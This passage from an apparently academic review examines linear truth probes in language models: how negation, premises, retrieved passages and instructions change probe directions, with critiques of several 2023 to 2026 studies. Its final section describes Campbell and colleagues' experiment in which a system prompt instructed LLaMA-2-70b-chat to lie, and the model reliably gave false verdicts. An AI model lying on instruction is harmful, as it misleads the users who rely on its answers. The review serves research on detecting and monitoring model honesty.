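Bao and colleagues take this as an answer to Levinstein and Herrmann, who attributed the failure on negated sentences to the probes. Four kinds of probe gave nearly the same results from the chat version of Llama-2-13B onwards, which suggests that the model matters more than the probe. In a control on affirmative statements about animals, giving Llama-3.1-8B random weights lowered the probes' AUROC from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58, so the probes could not create a truth direction that the model had not learned in training.

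However, an AUROC just above 0.5 counts as a success here, although such a probe would be useless in practice. The results also come from only one layer per model, chosen by Bürger and colleagues' criterion. For the base version of Llama-3.1-8B that is layer 12, where Poulis and colleagues found t_G and t_P equally strong in the instruction-tuned version. When the two are equally strong, a probe should perform near chance, with some topics above 0.5 and some below, so four successes out of six are unsurprising. The choice of layer may also partly explain the result for Llama-2-7B, because at most layers only the Spanish vocabulary statements separated clearly.

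Bao and colleagues gave two reasons for not using TTPD, the classifier that Bürger and colleagues built on t_G:

- TTPD is useful when the affirmative truth direction differs from the general one, and they argue that the two become more consistent as models improve.
- In Llama-3.1-8B, on yes-no questions about a passage, TTPD's outputs and calibration closely resembled those of a difference-of-means probe.

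The first reason goes beyond what they measured, which was transfer. Transfer requires only that t_G be longer than t_P, and if t_G is just slightly longer, the affirmative truth vector is still almost 45 degrees from t_G. The second reason is expected, because they trained the difference-of-means probe on both polarities, which gives it practically the same direction as TTPD.

### All four sentence types in a small model

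*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) examines the reversal in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a much smaller model than those Bao and colleagues tested. The paper is an unreviewed preprint by a single independent researcher, and its polarity results come from this one model.

Vicidomini wrote each fact in four forms: affirmative and true, affirmative and false, negated and true, and negated and false. The two truth vectors can therefore be computed from the same facts. At layer 14 of 28, which was chosen using only affirmative sentences, the cosine between the two vectors was −0.415. If t_G and t_P are perpendicular, this cosine implies that t_P is about 1.6 times as long as t_G.

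The tests used facts that played no part in fitting the directions:

| Direction | Test sentences | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | affirmative | 0.981 |
| Affirmative | negated | 0.079 |
| t_G | negated | 0.954 |

The reversal is stronger than the simple calculation predicts. Given an affirmative AUROC of 0.981 and a cosine of −0.415, the calculation predicts an AUROC of about 0.2 on negated sentences, but the observed value is 0.079. One possible reason is that true and false negated sentences lie further apart, relative to their spread, than true and false affirmative ones do. The calculation seems to predict the direction of the effect more reliably than its size.

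Vicidomini also recovered the polarity-sensitive direction without using polarity labels. The method uses pairs of sentences that have the same polarity but differ in truth, with affirmative and negated pairs mixed together. For each pair, Vicidomini subtracted the activation of the false sentence from that of the true one, stacked the differences as rows of a matrix, and used a singular value decomposition to find the direction along which the rows extend furthest. Swapping the true and false sentences in a pair reverses the sign of its row but leaves this direction unchanged, so the method requires only that the two sentences differ in truth, not a label for which one is true. At layer 15, the resulting direction had a cosine of 0.959 with t_P, ignoring sign, and only 0.157 with t_G.

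The two-dimensional model explains why this works. The difference is about 2(t_G + t_P) for an affirmative pair and about 2(t_G − t_P) for a negated pair. With equal numbers of both, the cross terms cancel in the sum of squares that the decomposition maximises. If t_G and t_P are perpendicular, the leading direction is whichever is longer. The method found t_P because it was longer than t_G at that layer, as the negative cosine had already suggested. In the later layers of Llama-3.1-8B, where t_G is longer, the same procedure should return t_G.

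The second dimension is easy to miss without negated sentences, because only the sum t_G + t_P is visible and a single direction can describe it. On Vicidomini's 45 affirmative pairs of common facts, one direction had an AUROC of 0.938, and adding a second gave 0.931.

### What the wording alone can explain

A probe can also reverse because it has learned something about the wording of the statements. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, another unreviewed preprint by a single author, compared Marks and Tegmark's published results with classifiers that use only the words, word pairs and short letter sequences in a statement, without a model's activations. Garg trained these classifiers on the same statements as the original probes and tested them on the same new sets. The table gives accuracy in percent, where chance is 50, for the classifiers and the original difference-of-means probes.

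| Training statements | Test statements | Wording only | LLaMA-2-13B probe | LLaMA-2-70B probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "larger than" and "smaller than" | Spanish vocabulary | 49 | 97 | 97 |
| Cities, affirmative and negated | Spanish vocabulary, negated | 50 | 96 | 99 |
| Cities, affirmative | Cities, negated | 35 | 75 | 37 |
| "larger than" | "smaller than" | 0 | 7 | 55 |

In the first two rows, the probes did far better than predictions from the wording alone, which is good evidence that they detect something the model computes. In both cases, the training data contained opposite kinds of statements, such as "larger than" and "smaller than".

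The last row shows a reversal in sentences that contain no "not". The wording classifier got 99% of new "larger than" statements right. A large first number, such as ninety, makes "is larger than" likely to be true, and the classifier could learn this from the text. The same number makes a "smaller than" statement likely to be false, so the classifier got every one of those wrong. The 13-billion-parameter model's probe did almost as badly on them, with 7% right. It may have detected which number was larger and ignored whether the sentence said "larger" or "smaller".

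The probe on the 70-billion-parameter model scored 55%, barely above chance but far above the wording classifier. Marks and Tegmark's plots seem more favourable because true and false comparisons separated in opposite directions in the 13-billion-parameter model but in a common direction in the larger one. Both results could be right if the probe ranks the "smaller than" statements well but has its threshold in the wrong place.

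The results for negated cities don't fit the trend with capability. The probe on the smaller model scored 75% and the one on the larger model 37%. Accuracy well below 50% on a balanced set can't come from a misplaced threshold alone, so at least part of the ranking must have reversed. Marks and Tegmark probed each model at only one position and layer, so the larger model may have been at an earlier stage of processing there. This is a guess without results for every layer.

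Garg also found a flaw in the test on negated cities. The negated set repeats every pair of city and country from the affirmative set with the label reversed. A classifier that memorises which pairs were true in training will therefore be wrong on the negated versions, which is how the wording classifier fell to 35%. Bao and colleagues also used the same facts for training and testing, so some of the failures they found in weaker models might come from memorised pairs. Vicidomini's result doesn't have this problem, because the reversal appeared on facts that were not in the probe's training data.

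### Harmfulness under negation

Most of this work concerns truth, but "not" can also change whether a sentence is harmful. In *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026) applied contrast-consistent search, which needs no labels, to harmful and safe statements. They tested 16 models with 110 million to 9 billion parameters.

The test uses two kinds of sentence pair. In one, "not" turns a harmful stereotype about a group into a safe statement. In the other, the two sentences are worded independently, such as "Women are too emotional to lead" and "Women are effective leaders in many fields." Each sentence is followed by "Yes" in one text and "No" in another, which gives four texts per pair. The probe gives each text a score between 0 and 1.

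Write s₊ and s₋ for the scores of the safe sentence with "Yes" and "No", and h₊ and h₋ for the scores of the harmful one. The measure closest to the question of negation is what Sadiekh and colleagues call the Contradiction Index:

CI = s₊h₊ + s₋h₋

The index is high if the probe accepts both the safe and the harmful sentence, or rejects both. If the safe and harmful sentences score 0.92 and 0.14 with "Yes", and 0.08 and 0.86 with "No", the index is about 0.20. If they score 0.85 and 0.88 with "Yes", and 0.15 and 0.12 with "No", it is about 0.77. The second pattern resembles how a probe along t_P would score truth, since t_P gives a sentence and its negation equal scores.

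They also defined a measure called Polar Consistency:

PC = ½[(s₊ − h₋)² + (s₋ − h₊)²] × sign(s₊ − h₊) × sign(h₋ − s₋)

The squared terms in Polar Consistency are small when accepting the safe sentence goes with rejecting the harmful one. The signs make the measure negative when the probe prefers the safe sentence with one ending and the harmful one with the other. Scores of 0.92, 0.08, 0.11 and 0.89 for s₊, s₋, h₊ and h₋ give about 0.001, which indicates strong consistency. But a probe that outputs 0.5 for every sentence scores 0, so Polar Consistency is hard to interpret without the Contradiction Index, which is 0.5 in that case. Neither measure changes if the safe and harmful sentences swap scores, so a separate accuracy measure is needed to tell which side the probe favours.

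Sadiekh and colleagues report that larger models separated harmful from safe statements more accurately and had more consistent scores, and that instruction-tuned models handled polarity more stably. As a control, they replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". This made the scores worse in models that had separated the two kinds of statement well, but not in models that lacked a robust separation. In the better models, the result therefore depended on the word "not" itself, not just on an extra token.

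It is less clear that these probes detect harmfulness. If the safe sentence in each pair is the one with "not", a probe that detects only "not" would separate the pairs perfectly and would also fail when "ttt" replaces "not". Levinstein and Herrmann's probes had the same problem with truth. The independently written pairs are a better test of harmfulness, but they don't isolate negation.

The experiment also doesn't show whether a harmfulness direction reverses, because Sadiekh and colleagues trained their probes on both sentences of each pair. A direct test would need both harmful and safe sentences, each with and without "not". A harmful sentence with "not" could claim, for example, that some group does not deserve to vote. Researchers could then fit a direction on the affirmative sentences alone and apply it unchanged to the negated ones, as Vicidomini did for truth.

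### A stage of processing or a stable feature

The evidence for a stage of processing is strongest for the reversal itself. In two Llama models of different generations, the direction reverses under negation in early layers but transfers in later ones. In the Qwen model, it still reverses halfway through the layers. This is consistent with a weaker model making the transition more slowly, but differences in training could also explain it.

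It is harder to say what happens to t_P after the reversal ends. Poulis and colleagues measured its share of the truth-related variance, which can fall because t_G grows while t_P stays the same length. Information from an early layer also stays in the residual stream unless a later layer cancels it. A model might still represent whether the claim without "not" is true and add a stronger representation of whether the whole sentence is true. The plane would then persist even though probes trained on affirmative statements no longer reversed.

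Bürger and colleagues found a similar plane in five other models, including Gemma-2-27B, which is compatible with both readings. They chose layers where true and false statements are far apart. Separation along t_P counts towards that distance as much as separation along t_G, so this choice may favour layers where t_P is still strong. Vicidomini found that a single direction fitted on affirmative pairs worked best between layer 10 of 28 and layer 20 of 32, depending on the model. Llama-3.1-8B's crossing at layer 12 of 32 falls in the same part of the network. A researcher who chooses a layer by its results on affirmative sentences can therefore easily pick one where the probe fails on negated sentences.

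For larger models, the two readings make partly different predictions:

- If t_P is only a stage, the reversal should end earlier relative to the model's depth, and t_P should become weak compared with the ordinary spread of activations in late layers.
- If t_P is a stable feature, it should remain easy to read in late layers of even the largest models, although t_G may be longer.

Both readings allow affirmative probes to work on negated sentences in the late layers of a large model, so the successes that Bao and colleagues counted don't show which reading is right. The studies also don't include very large models. Poulis and colleagues tested models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, and the largest model Bao and colleagues tested had 70 billion.

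A better test would use several sizes of model from one family, measure both vectors at every layer relative to the spread of activations, and use separate facts for fitting and testing. Vicidomini's decomposition could serve as a check, since its leading direction should switch from t_P to t_G at the layer where affirmative probes stop reversing under negation. If t_P is still easy to read in much later layers, the model retains information about whether the inner claim is true.

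## Premises and supplied passages as context

An earlier sentence can change whether a later one is true, just as the word "not" can change the truth of the sentence that contains it. For example, "The children are wet" has no definite truth value on its own, but it is true after a sentence that describes the same children playing in water. A good truth probe should score it higher after that sentence than on its own, and adding a line of random letters before it should not change the score.

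Sensitivity to context is an error only when the context is irrelevant to the sentence. When a relevant premise makes a sentence true, the activation should move along the truth direction, which can stay the same. This differs from negation, where the direction itself reverses. A study of added text has to distinguish these two effects.

### Premises before a hypothesis

Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, measured how a probe's score for a sentence, the hypothesis, changes when premises come before it. They used two datasets:

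- EntailmentBank contains school science questions and facts that support the right answers. One question asks whether New York has its shortest period of daylight in December or June. The premises state that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December falls in its winter. They entail a hypothesis that gives December as the answer and contradict one that gives June.
- SNLI contains pairs of sentences about photographs. The prompt tells the model that it is looking at a picture A, next to an unrelated picture B. The premise might describe picture A as four children playing in some water, and the hypothesis might be that the children are wet.

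A model may have learned the science facts in training. It has no access to the pictures that SNLI's premises describe, so it can judge whether a hypothesis is true only from the premise.

Schouten and colleagues ended every premise and hypothesis with "is correct" or "is incorrect" instead of using "not" for negation. They chose this form because "four children are not playing in some water" still suggests that there are four children. They read the activation at the full stop that ends the hypothesis and compared five conditions.

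| Premise before "The children are wet" | Proper effect on its probability |
|---|---|
| none | (baseline) |
| four children are playing in water, "correct" | rises |
| four children are playing in water, "incorrect" | falls or stays at the baseline |
| a description of picture B | none |
| random letters in place of the words | none |

Rejecting the premise removes a reason to believe the hypothesis, so the hypothesis should not become more likely. It need not become less likely than it was at the start, because the children could be wet from rain.

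Schouten and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B, and OLMo-7B with and without instruction tuning. They fitted difference-of-means probes, logistic regression and contrast-consistent search. Because contrast-consistent search often failed to settle on a good solution, they added a variant, contrast-consistent reflection, which searches for the mirror plane that best maps the activation of each "incorrect" version onto that of its "correct" version. They fitted each probe twice, once on hypotheses alone and once on hypotheses that followed affirmed premises.

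### The premise effect and the four error scores

Write p(h) for the probability that the probe gives the hypothesis alone. Write p(h; q₊) for its probability after an affirmed premise, p(h; q₋) after a negated one, p(h; q′) after an unrelated one and p(h; q̃) after a scrambled one. The premise effect is

PE = p(h; q₊) − p(h)

Each of the four error scores divides a change in probability by the premise effect, so that probes which react strongly to everything can be compared with probes that barely react. Suppose that the five probabilities, in the order above, are 0.50, 0.80, 0.56, 0.59 and 0.44. The premise effect is then 0.30, and the scores are:

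- E1 = |p(h; q̃) − p(h)| / |PE|, the effect of a scrambled premise. Here it is 0.06 / 0.30 = 0.2.
- E2 = |p(h; q′) − p(h)| / |PE|, the effect of an unrelated premise. Here it is 0.09 / 0.30 = 0.3.
- E3 = max{(p(h; q₋) − p(h)) / PE, 0}, which is above zero if the negated premise moves the probability the same way as the affirmed one. Here it is 0.06 / 0.30 = 0.2.
- E4 = |p(h; q₋) − p(h; q₊)| / |PE|, the gap between the negated and the affirmed premise. Here it is 0.24 / 0.30 = 0.8.

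E1 and E2 should both be zero. E3 and E4 test two different ways of treating a premise. A conditional belief accepts the prompt's label for the premise, so a premise labeled "incorrect" should not support the hypothesis, and E3 should be zero. A marginal belief depends on the model's own estimate of whether the premise is true, so the label makes no difference and E4 should be zero.

The two scores cannot both be zero if the premise has any effect. Let x be the change caused by the negated premise, divided by the premise effect. Then E3 = max(x, 0) and E4 = |x − 1|. E3 is zero only if x is at most 0, and E4 is zero only if x is 1. Their sum is 1 when x is between 0 and 1, and larger otherwise.

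| x | What the negated premise does | E3 + E4 |
|---|---|---|
| below 0 | moves the probability the opposite way | 1 − x, so above 1 |
| 0 to 1 | moves it the same way, but no further than the affirmed premise | 1 |
| above 1 | moves it the same way, and further | 2x − 1, so above 1 |

Schouten and colleagues treat a sum of 1 as the best possible result. When x is above 1, a sum above 1 does indicate a mistake on either view of the premise, since rejecting a supporting premise should never raise the hypothesis's probability more than asserting it does. But the sum can also exceed 1 for a sensible probe. If a probe lowers the probability after "incorrect" by as much as it raises it after "correct", x is −1 and the sum is 2, although this behavior is reasonable for a conditional belief.

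The marginal belief is also a somewhat awkward category, because a perfectly consistent reasoner would show no premise effect. In probability theory, summing over the cases where the premise is true and where it is false gives back the original probability of the hypothesis. The category makes sense only for a model that fails to use some of its knowledge until the prompt mentions it.

### Results by layer and model

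The table shows averages for Llama-2-7B. The logistic regression results come from the layer where the probe was most accurate on hypotheses after affirmed premises. "Output" is the model's own preference between the words "correct" and "incorrect". The two probability columns cover hypotheses that the affirmed premise entails. The average probability without a premise was about 0.5 in every row.

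| Dataset and method | Layer | Accuracy | After affirmed premise | After negated premise | E1 | E2 | E3 | E4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank, output | last | 80% | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.31 | 1.11 |
| EntailmentBank, fitted without premises | 16 | 93% | 0.78 | 0.59 | 1.04 | 0.90 | 0.21 | 1.36 |
| EntailmentBank, fitted with premises | 18 | 96% | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.08 | 1.16 |
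| SNLI, output | last | 62% | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.36 | 1.35 |
| SNLI, fitted without premises | 13 | 85% | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 1.13 | 0.89 | 1.13 |
| SNLI, fitted with premises | 16 | 95% | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.42 |

The probes fitted without premises reached 93% accuracy on EntailmentBank when premises were present, against 96% for probes refitted with premises. Difference-of-means probes reached 89% in both cases. Adding a premise therefore did not reverse the direction the way "not" does in early layers. Bao and colleagues had similarly found that probes fitted on plain statements transfer to questions about a supplied passage. Contrast-consistent reflection transferred less well, reaching 63% when fitted without premises and 87% when fitted with them.

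Schouten and colleagues found no layer where a probe was both accurate and insensitive to premises, even when they fitted the probe on hypotheses alone. They conclude that the model does not keep its belief before reading any premise fully separate from what it takes from the context.

Irrelevant text also changed the probes' probabilities a lot. E1 and E2 were often close to 1 for probes fitted without premises, so scrambled letters changed the probability about as much as a relevant premise did. Fitting with premises roughly halved both scores. The larger Llama was not consistently better. On EntailmentBank, its most accurate logistic regression probes fitted with and without premises were both at layer 17 of 40. The one fitted without premises had an E1 of 1.80 and an E2 of 1.45, and the one fitted with premises had 0.54 and 0.48.

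Three features of the test make these scores hard to interpret exactly:

- The scores use absolute changes, so random fluctuations count as errors and never cancel. Dividing by a small premise effect then inflates them. Schouten and colleagues use trimmed averages, which drop the most extreme values, but this only partly solves the problem.
- The "unrelated" premises in EntailmentBank are facts that its makers considered for the same question and then left out. One of them, for a question about visibility in fog, is that clouds and dust block visible light. A change in the score after that sentence may be justified.
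- An added sentence might shift every activation by the same amount, whatever the sentence means. This probably explains little of the effect, because the probability of a hypothesis combines the scores of its "correct" and "incorrect" versions, and a shift that raises both equally cancels out.

The scrambled premises avoid the problem with related facts, and their scores are about as high, so the probes do seem to react to text that should not matter. Ravfogel and colleagues describe how true statements cluster together in text. A model that had learned this pattern would represent a hypothesis as more likely to be true after any true sentence, which may explain the reaction to unrelated facts but cannot explain the effect of random letters.

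Calling a supporting premise "incorrect" had a larger effect on EntailmentBank than on SNLI. On EntailmentBank, with probes fitted with premises, it lowered the average probability from 0.92 to 0.60, not far above the baseline of 0.5. This is close to a conditional belief. On SNLI, the probability only fell from 0.93 to 0.77, so the probe still largely treated the rejected description as support. One would expect the reverse, because a model that has learned the science facts in training has some reason to ignore the label, but it has no such reason when it cannot see the picture described.

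The SNLI result resembles the early stage of negation, when a probe seems to respond to the claim without "not". The words "children", "playing" and "water" may make "wet" more plausible whatever verdict follows them. The result may also arise because a wrong description is often nearly right. If three children are playing in the water, the premise is incorrect, but the children are still wet.

Another weakness of SNLI is that its labels are partly predictable from the hypotheses alone. A probe fitted only on hypotheses can learn the patterns that predict the labels instead of truth. The logistic regression probe in the fifth row of the table probably did this to some extent, because it gave entailed hypotheses a higher probability after a rejected premise (0.75) than after an affirmed one (0.67).

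The most accurate difference-of-means and logistic regression probes were at layers 13 to 19 of 32 in Llama-2-7B and at layers 17 to 20 of 40 in Llama-2-13B. Choosing the layer with the lowest error scores, rather than the highest accuracy, sometimes selected a probe that had learned almost nothing. For the difference-of-means probe fitted on SNLI hypotheses, this method selected layer 32, where accuracy was 45%.

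Instruction tuning made the verdict on the premise matter more in the later layers of OLMo, where E4 was larger relative to E3 in the tuned model than in the untuned one. Schouten and colleagues suggest that tuning makes a model more likely to represent earlier assertions as true, which fits training that rewards following the prompt. The evidence comes from only one pair of models.

### Moving the premise's activation

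These results show that a probe's score responds to a premise, but not whether the model uses the truth direction to connect the premise to the hypothesis. To test this, Schouten and colleagues ran Llama-2-13B on affirmed premises from EntailmentBank. In layers 8 to 14, they subtracted a probe's direction from the activations over the premise's verdict and the full stop after it. They then let the model process the hypothesis as usual and used the same direction to read the hypothesis's probability.

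The probability of entailed hypotheses fell, by around ten percentage points at most, and that of contradicted hypotheses rose. If the model had only copied the shifted activation from the premise to the hypothesis, both probabilities would have moved in the same direction, so it must have taken into account how the two sentences are related.

All the shifts had the same length, and the direction from logistic regression had a smaller effect than those from difference of means and contrast-consistent reflection. Marks and Tegmark had found a similar gap in the same model. So the choice of direction matters, though a random direction of the same length would have been a useful comparison. An affirmed premise raises the probability of an entailed hypothesis in this model from about 0.50 to 0.85 on average, and moving the premise along the truth direction undoes less than a third of that increase.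 The rest may depend on other directions, tokens or layers.

Schouten and colleagues conclude that truth directions help carry information from premise to hypothesis, but that the probes' scores are too inconsistent to count as the model's beliefs. They acknowledge that the inconsistency could come from either the probes or the model, and they used several kinds of probe to reduce the chance that a flaw in one method explains the results.

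### The angle between vectors with and without a passage

Many systems that use language models look up documents and add them to the prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. If an added document changed the truth direction itself, a probe fitted on plain statements would become unreliable. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) set out to measure this change directly in *How Context Shapes Truth*.

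They wrote four prompts for each statement, asking the model to support or refute it, with or without a relevant passage. They stored the activations at the last token of each prompt, just before the model began its answer. Supporting a true statement or refuting a false one gave a true answer, and the opposite instruction gave a false one. They defined the statement's truth vector as the activation before the true answer minus the activation before the false answer.

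From the two vectors for each statement, one with the passage and one without, they computed two quantities:

- the angle θ between the vectors, as a measure of how far the truth direction turns
- the length of the vector with the passage divided by the length without it, as a measure of whether the passage pushes true and false further apart

They averaged both quantities over all the statements in a dataset. The formula for the second can also be read as a ratio of squared lengths, in which case a value of 1.18 would mean that the vector grew by only about 9%.

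The four models in the experiment were instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-Nemo-12B, Qwen3-4B and SmolLM3-3B. The eight datasets contained 500 to 1,736 statements each. They included fact-checked claims about geography, politics and science, claims about films with a synopsis as the passage, and claims about which companies a bill affects. Two others came from ConflictQA, where the passage either supports or contradicts what a model learned in training.

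### Why the truth label cancels

These vectors depend on the truth of the statement only through their sign, and the sign has no effect on either quantity. Let *s* be the activation after the prompt to support the statement and *r* the activation after the prompt to refute it. With τ as the truth label again, +1 or −1, the truth vector is

v = τ(s − r)

Write d₀ for *s* − *r* without the passage and d₁ for the same difference with it. The cosine of the angle is

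(τd₀ · τd₁) / (|τd₀| |τd₁|) = τ²(d₀ · d₁) / (|d₀| |d₁|) = (d₀ · d₁) / (|d₀| |d₁|)

because τ² is always 1. The ratio is |τd₁| / |τd₀| = |d₁| / |d₀|. If somebody replaced every truth label in the dataset with the result of a coin toss, the average angle and the average ratio would be exactly the same. They measure how a passage changes the difference between being told to support a statement and being told to refute it.

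Truth may still influence the difference *s* − *r*, which could have two parts. One part, I, is the effect of the instruction to support rather than refute, which is the same for every statement, and the other, C, separates true answers from false ones. The difference is I + C for a true statement, because supporting it gives a true answer, and I − C for a false statement, because supporting it gives a false answer. Any representation of whether the statement itself is true, independent of the answer, is the same in both prompts and cancels in the subtraction.

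With the sign included, the vector is C + I for true statements and C − I for false ones. Averaging over equal numbers of true and false statements cancels the I terms and leaves C. This average corresponds to a difference-of-means truth direction for answers, and its angle would show whether a passage rotates that direction. Adarsh and colleagues instead computed the angle for each statement and averaged the angles, so the I terms do not cancel.

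Two invented cases show how much this can matter. Without the passage, I is (4, 0, 0) and C is (0, 0, 1) in both cases.

| With the passage | Average angle θ per statement | Angle between the averaged truth vectors |
|---|---|---|
| I stays the same, C becomes (0, 0, −1) | 28° | 180° |
| I becomes (0, 4, 0), C stays the same | 87° | 0° |

The truth direction reverses completely in the first case, where θ is small, and doesn't move at all in the second, where θ is close to a right angle. How misleading the real measurements are depends on the relative size of I and C. The model has been told which answer to give and is about to give it, so I could easily be large.

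### Three phases across the layers

In the early layers of all four models, the vectors with and without the passage were almost perpendicular. In Llama and Mistral, the angle began to fall around layer 9 and was smallest near layer 15. In the two smaller models, it stayed high until layers 14 to 16 and was smallest at layers 20 to 25. After the minimum, the angle mostly levelled off, though it rose again in some datasets, and it never reached zero.

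Adarsh and colleagues connect this with earlier findings that early layers process the form of the input, middle layers process its meaning, and later layers predict the next token. The angle does not depend on the truth labels, so a simpler explanation also fits. In early layers, little information about the prescribed answer may have reached the last token of the prompt, so the two differences are nearly perpendicular. Once the model has moved the prescribed answer to that token, the differences become similar whether or not there is a passage.

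The length ratio typically peaked in the middle layers, nearly always above 1, and then declined. In the last layer, Llama's average was significantly above 1 in seven of the eight datasets, with values up to 1.34. Mistral's was significantly above 1 in only three and fell as low as 0.85 in another dataset. The claim that context generally increases the separation of true and false therefore holds better for some models than for others. Strictly, a ratio above 1 means only that context increased the separation between the two prescribed answers.

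### Relevant, random and contradicting passages

Adarsh and colleagues also replaced the relevant passage with five kinds of irrelevant text: random letters, random words, grammatical nonsense, random Wikipedia paragraphs, and passages belonging to other statements in the same dataset. They compared the results in the last layer.

In the two larger models, relevant passages usually turned the vectors further than irrelevant ones, by 18 to 21 degrees more for political claims in Mistral. In the two smaller models, the angles usually did not differ, but relevant passages lengthened the vectors more. Most of these findings remained significant after a strict correction for the number of tests, though few differences in angle did for the smaller models. For claims about companies and bills, however, relevant passages often had no more effect than random ones. Adarsh and colleagues suggest that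 the models struggled with the difficult legal language.

They also suggest that the smaller models, with 2,048 or 2,560 dimensions, have less room for separate directions than the larger ones, with 4,096 and 5,120. But they tested only four models, from four developers, so many other differences could explain the result.

On ConflictQA, passages that contradict learned knowledge consistently gave larger angles than passages that agree with it. In Llama, contradicting passages turned the vectors 13 to 22 degrees further than the five kinds of irrelevant text did. Agreeing passages turned them about 2 degrees further than random letters or words did, but 7 to 10 degrees less than nonsense sentences, Wikipedia paragraphs or mismatched passages did. In Llama, Mistral and Qwen, the angle for contradicting passages rose again in later layers, which Adarsh and colleagues suggest may mean the model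 is still processing the conflict.

An effect on truth could produce this pattern. If the passage overrides the model's memory, the answer that the model had represented as true is now represented as false, so C reverses and the angle grows. But a change in I would produce the same pattern, for instance if the model's representation of an instruction to argue for a claim changes when the passage argues against that claim. Only an analysis that keeps the truth labels can distinguish these explanations.

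Adarsh and colleagues note that ConflictQA targets the knowledge of larger models, so these four models may never have held the beliefs that the passages contradict. They also kept only statements for which the model followed all four prompts. With an agreeing passage, Llama followed the instruction only 41% of the time and Qwen 46%. The comparison therefore omits many statements, perhaps the ones where the passage influenced the model most.

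Truth labels do matter in two of the paper's other experiments. Probes trained to separate true from false answers were usually most accurate in the middle layers, so the activations there contain information about whether the coming answer will be true. In a steering experiment, Adarsh and colleagues added a difference-of-means direction to the activations and looked for the layer and strength that reversed the most answers. With a passage in the prompt, this reversed every test answer in Llama, Mistral and SmolLM, but 11% to 100% of them in Qwen, depending on the dataset. On balanced data, a direction that encoded only "support" versus "refute" could turn true answers false and false answers true in only about half the cases, so the results for Llama, Mistral and SmolLM are better evidence of a truth direction than the angles are.

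Neither experiment shows whether this direction is the same with and without a passage. Adarsh and colleagues could test this with their existing activations by averaging the signed vectors over balanced statements in each condition and measuring the angle between the two averages. They could also apply a probe trained in one condition to the other without retraining it, as Schouten and colleagues did with premises.

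Adarsh and colleagues propose using the angle to monitor retrieval systems. An unusually large angle in later layers could signal that a document conflicts with what the model learned, and a missing drop in the middle layers could signal that the model is ignoring the document. Because the truth label cancels, an operator could compute the angle for claims whose truth nobody has checked. The reported differences are averages over hundreds of statements, so it is unclear whether the angle reliably identifies individual bad documents.

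## Instructions to judge, to lie or to play a role

Unlike a premise, an instruction usually can't change whether a sentence is true. Paris is in France whether a user asks the model to judge that statement, lie about it, or play someone who believes otherwise. A truth probe should therefore rank statements the same way in all three cases. But an instruction does change the prescribed answer, the one that the prompt asks for, and a probe may follow that instead of the truth.

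### A request for a verdict

Poulis and colleagues compared a bare statement, such as "The city of Paris is in France.", with the same statement inside a request, which put "Is the following correct?" on the line before it and "Answer:" after it. As in their negation test, they fitted a logistic regression probe at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, reading the statement's full stop in the bare prompt and the colon after "Answer" in the request. They wrote three other requests, one of which asked whether the statement was TRUE or FALSE.

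Some statements were about the locations of cities, including negated sentences and pairs joined by "and". Others counted how many cities in a list belong to a country. The rest were sums with one, two or three operations, such as "37 + 15 = 52."

For the simple statements about cities, the probe from the bare prompt was almost perpendicular to the probe from the request. For sums and counting, the two became more similar in the last layers. Probes from differently worded requests were closely aligned.

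When Poulis and colleagues applied the bare-prompt probes unchanged to prompts with the request, the AUROC on simple city statements dropped sharply, but only at certain layers. The AUROC on counting was lower at every layer, while probes for sums lost only some accuracy. The probes therefore often transferred better than the near-perpendicular angles between probes from the two contexts would suggest. The probing method can explain this, because whether a probe transfers depends on its angle to the truth vector in the new context, not on its angle to another probe's weights.

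For example, suppose that truth moves an activation by (4, 4) under both of two prompts. Under one prompt, activations have a standard deviation of 4 along the first axis and 1 along the second, and under the other prompt these are swapped. Logistic regression gives more weight to the less noisy axis, so it finds directions proportional to (0.25, 4) and (4, 0.25). Their cosine is only 0.12, even though the two truth vectors are identical. Each probe still has an AUROC of 0.77 under the other prompt.

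The request also improved transfer from arithmetic to facts. At layer 25, a probe fitted on bare one-step sums had an average AUROC of 0.96 on the simple city statements, while a probe fitted on two-step sums did poorly. With any of the requests, the two probes reached 1.0 and 0.96 respectively. Transfer to the counting statements remained weak. The gain depended on the model family, and in the Gemma models the transfer from counting to simple city statements improved most. One possible explanation is that a request for a verdict gives sums and city sentences the same few possible answers, and a probe can read the answer just before the model writes it.

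### What the controls show about the request

The bare prompt ends in a full stop and the request in a colon, so the difference between the probes could come from the punctuation. Poulis and colleagues tested this with a version of the request that ended in a full stop ("Answer."). In the layers where truth becomes readable, its probes were closely aligned with those from the colon version, and both were equally far from the bare-prompt probes. The choice of last token therefore matters little.

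But in another control, they kept the question and removed the word "Answer", so that the prompt ended with the statement's own full stop again. The probes were then closely aligned with those from bare statements. So the question hardly changes the truth direction at the end of the statement. A different direction appears a token or two later, where the model is about to answer.

Poulis and colleagues also replaced the question with the nonsense sentence "Green table running bright." or with "Read the following sentence.", and kept "Answer:" at the end. Probes trained with these prompts also had a low cosine similarity to the bare-prompt probes at most layers, though not as low as with the real requests. The prompts did not improve transfer from sums to cities. Reading the activation after "Answer:" seems to explain part of the change in direction, while the better transfer seems to require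 a request for a verdict.

Poulis and colleagues conclude that instructions change the geometry of truth probes, but their controls support the narrower claim that truth has one direction at the end of a statement and another just before the model gives its verdict. Studies of lying have usually probed the second position.

### Honest and lying system prompts

In *Localizing Lying in Llama*, an early study of instructed lying, Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023) asked LLaMA-2-70b-chat whether statements were true or false. They used a system prompt, the text that sets a chat model's general behaviour, to tell the model either to be honest or to lie. To exclude cases where the model didn't know the answer, they kept only statements that a smaller model had judged correctly with a probability above 85%.

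When told to lie, the model tended to write "False" immediately but put other words before "True", so its first word was biased towards "False". Campbell and colleagues solved this by starting the reply themselves, with words such as "The statement is definitely", so that the model's answer came next. With the best prompts, the model was right over 95% of the time when told to be honest and often under 5% of the time when told to lie. To be wrong so reliably, it must have worked out which answer was right.

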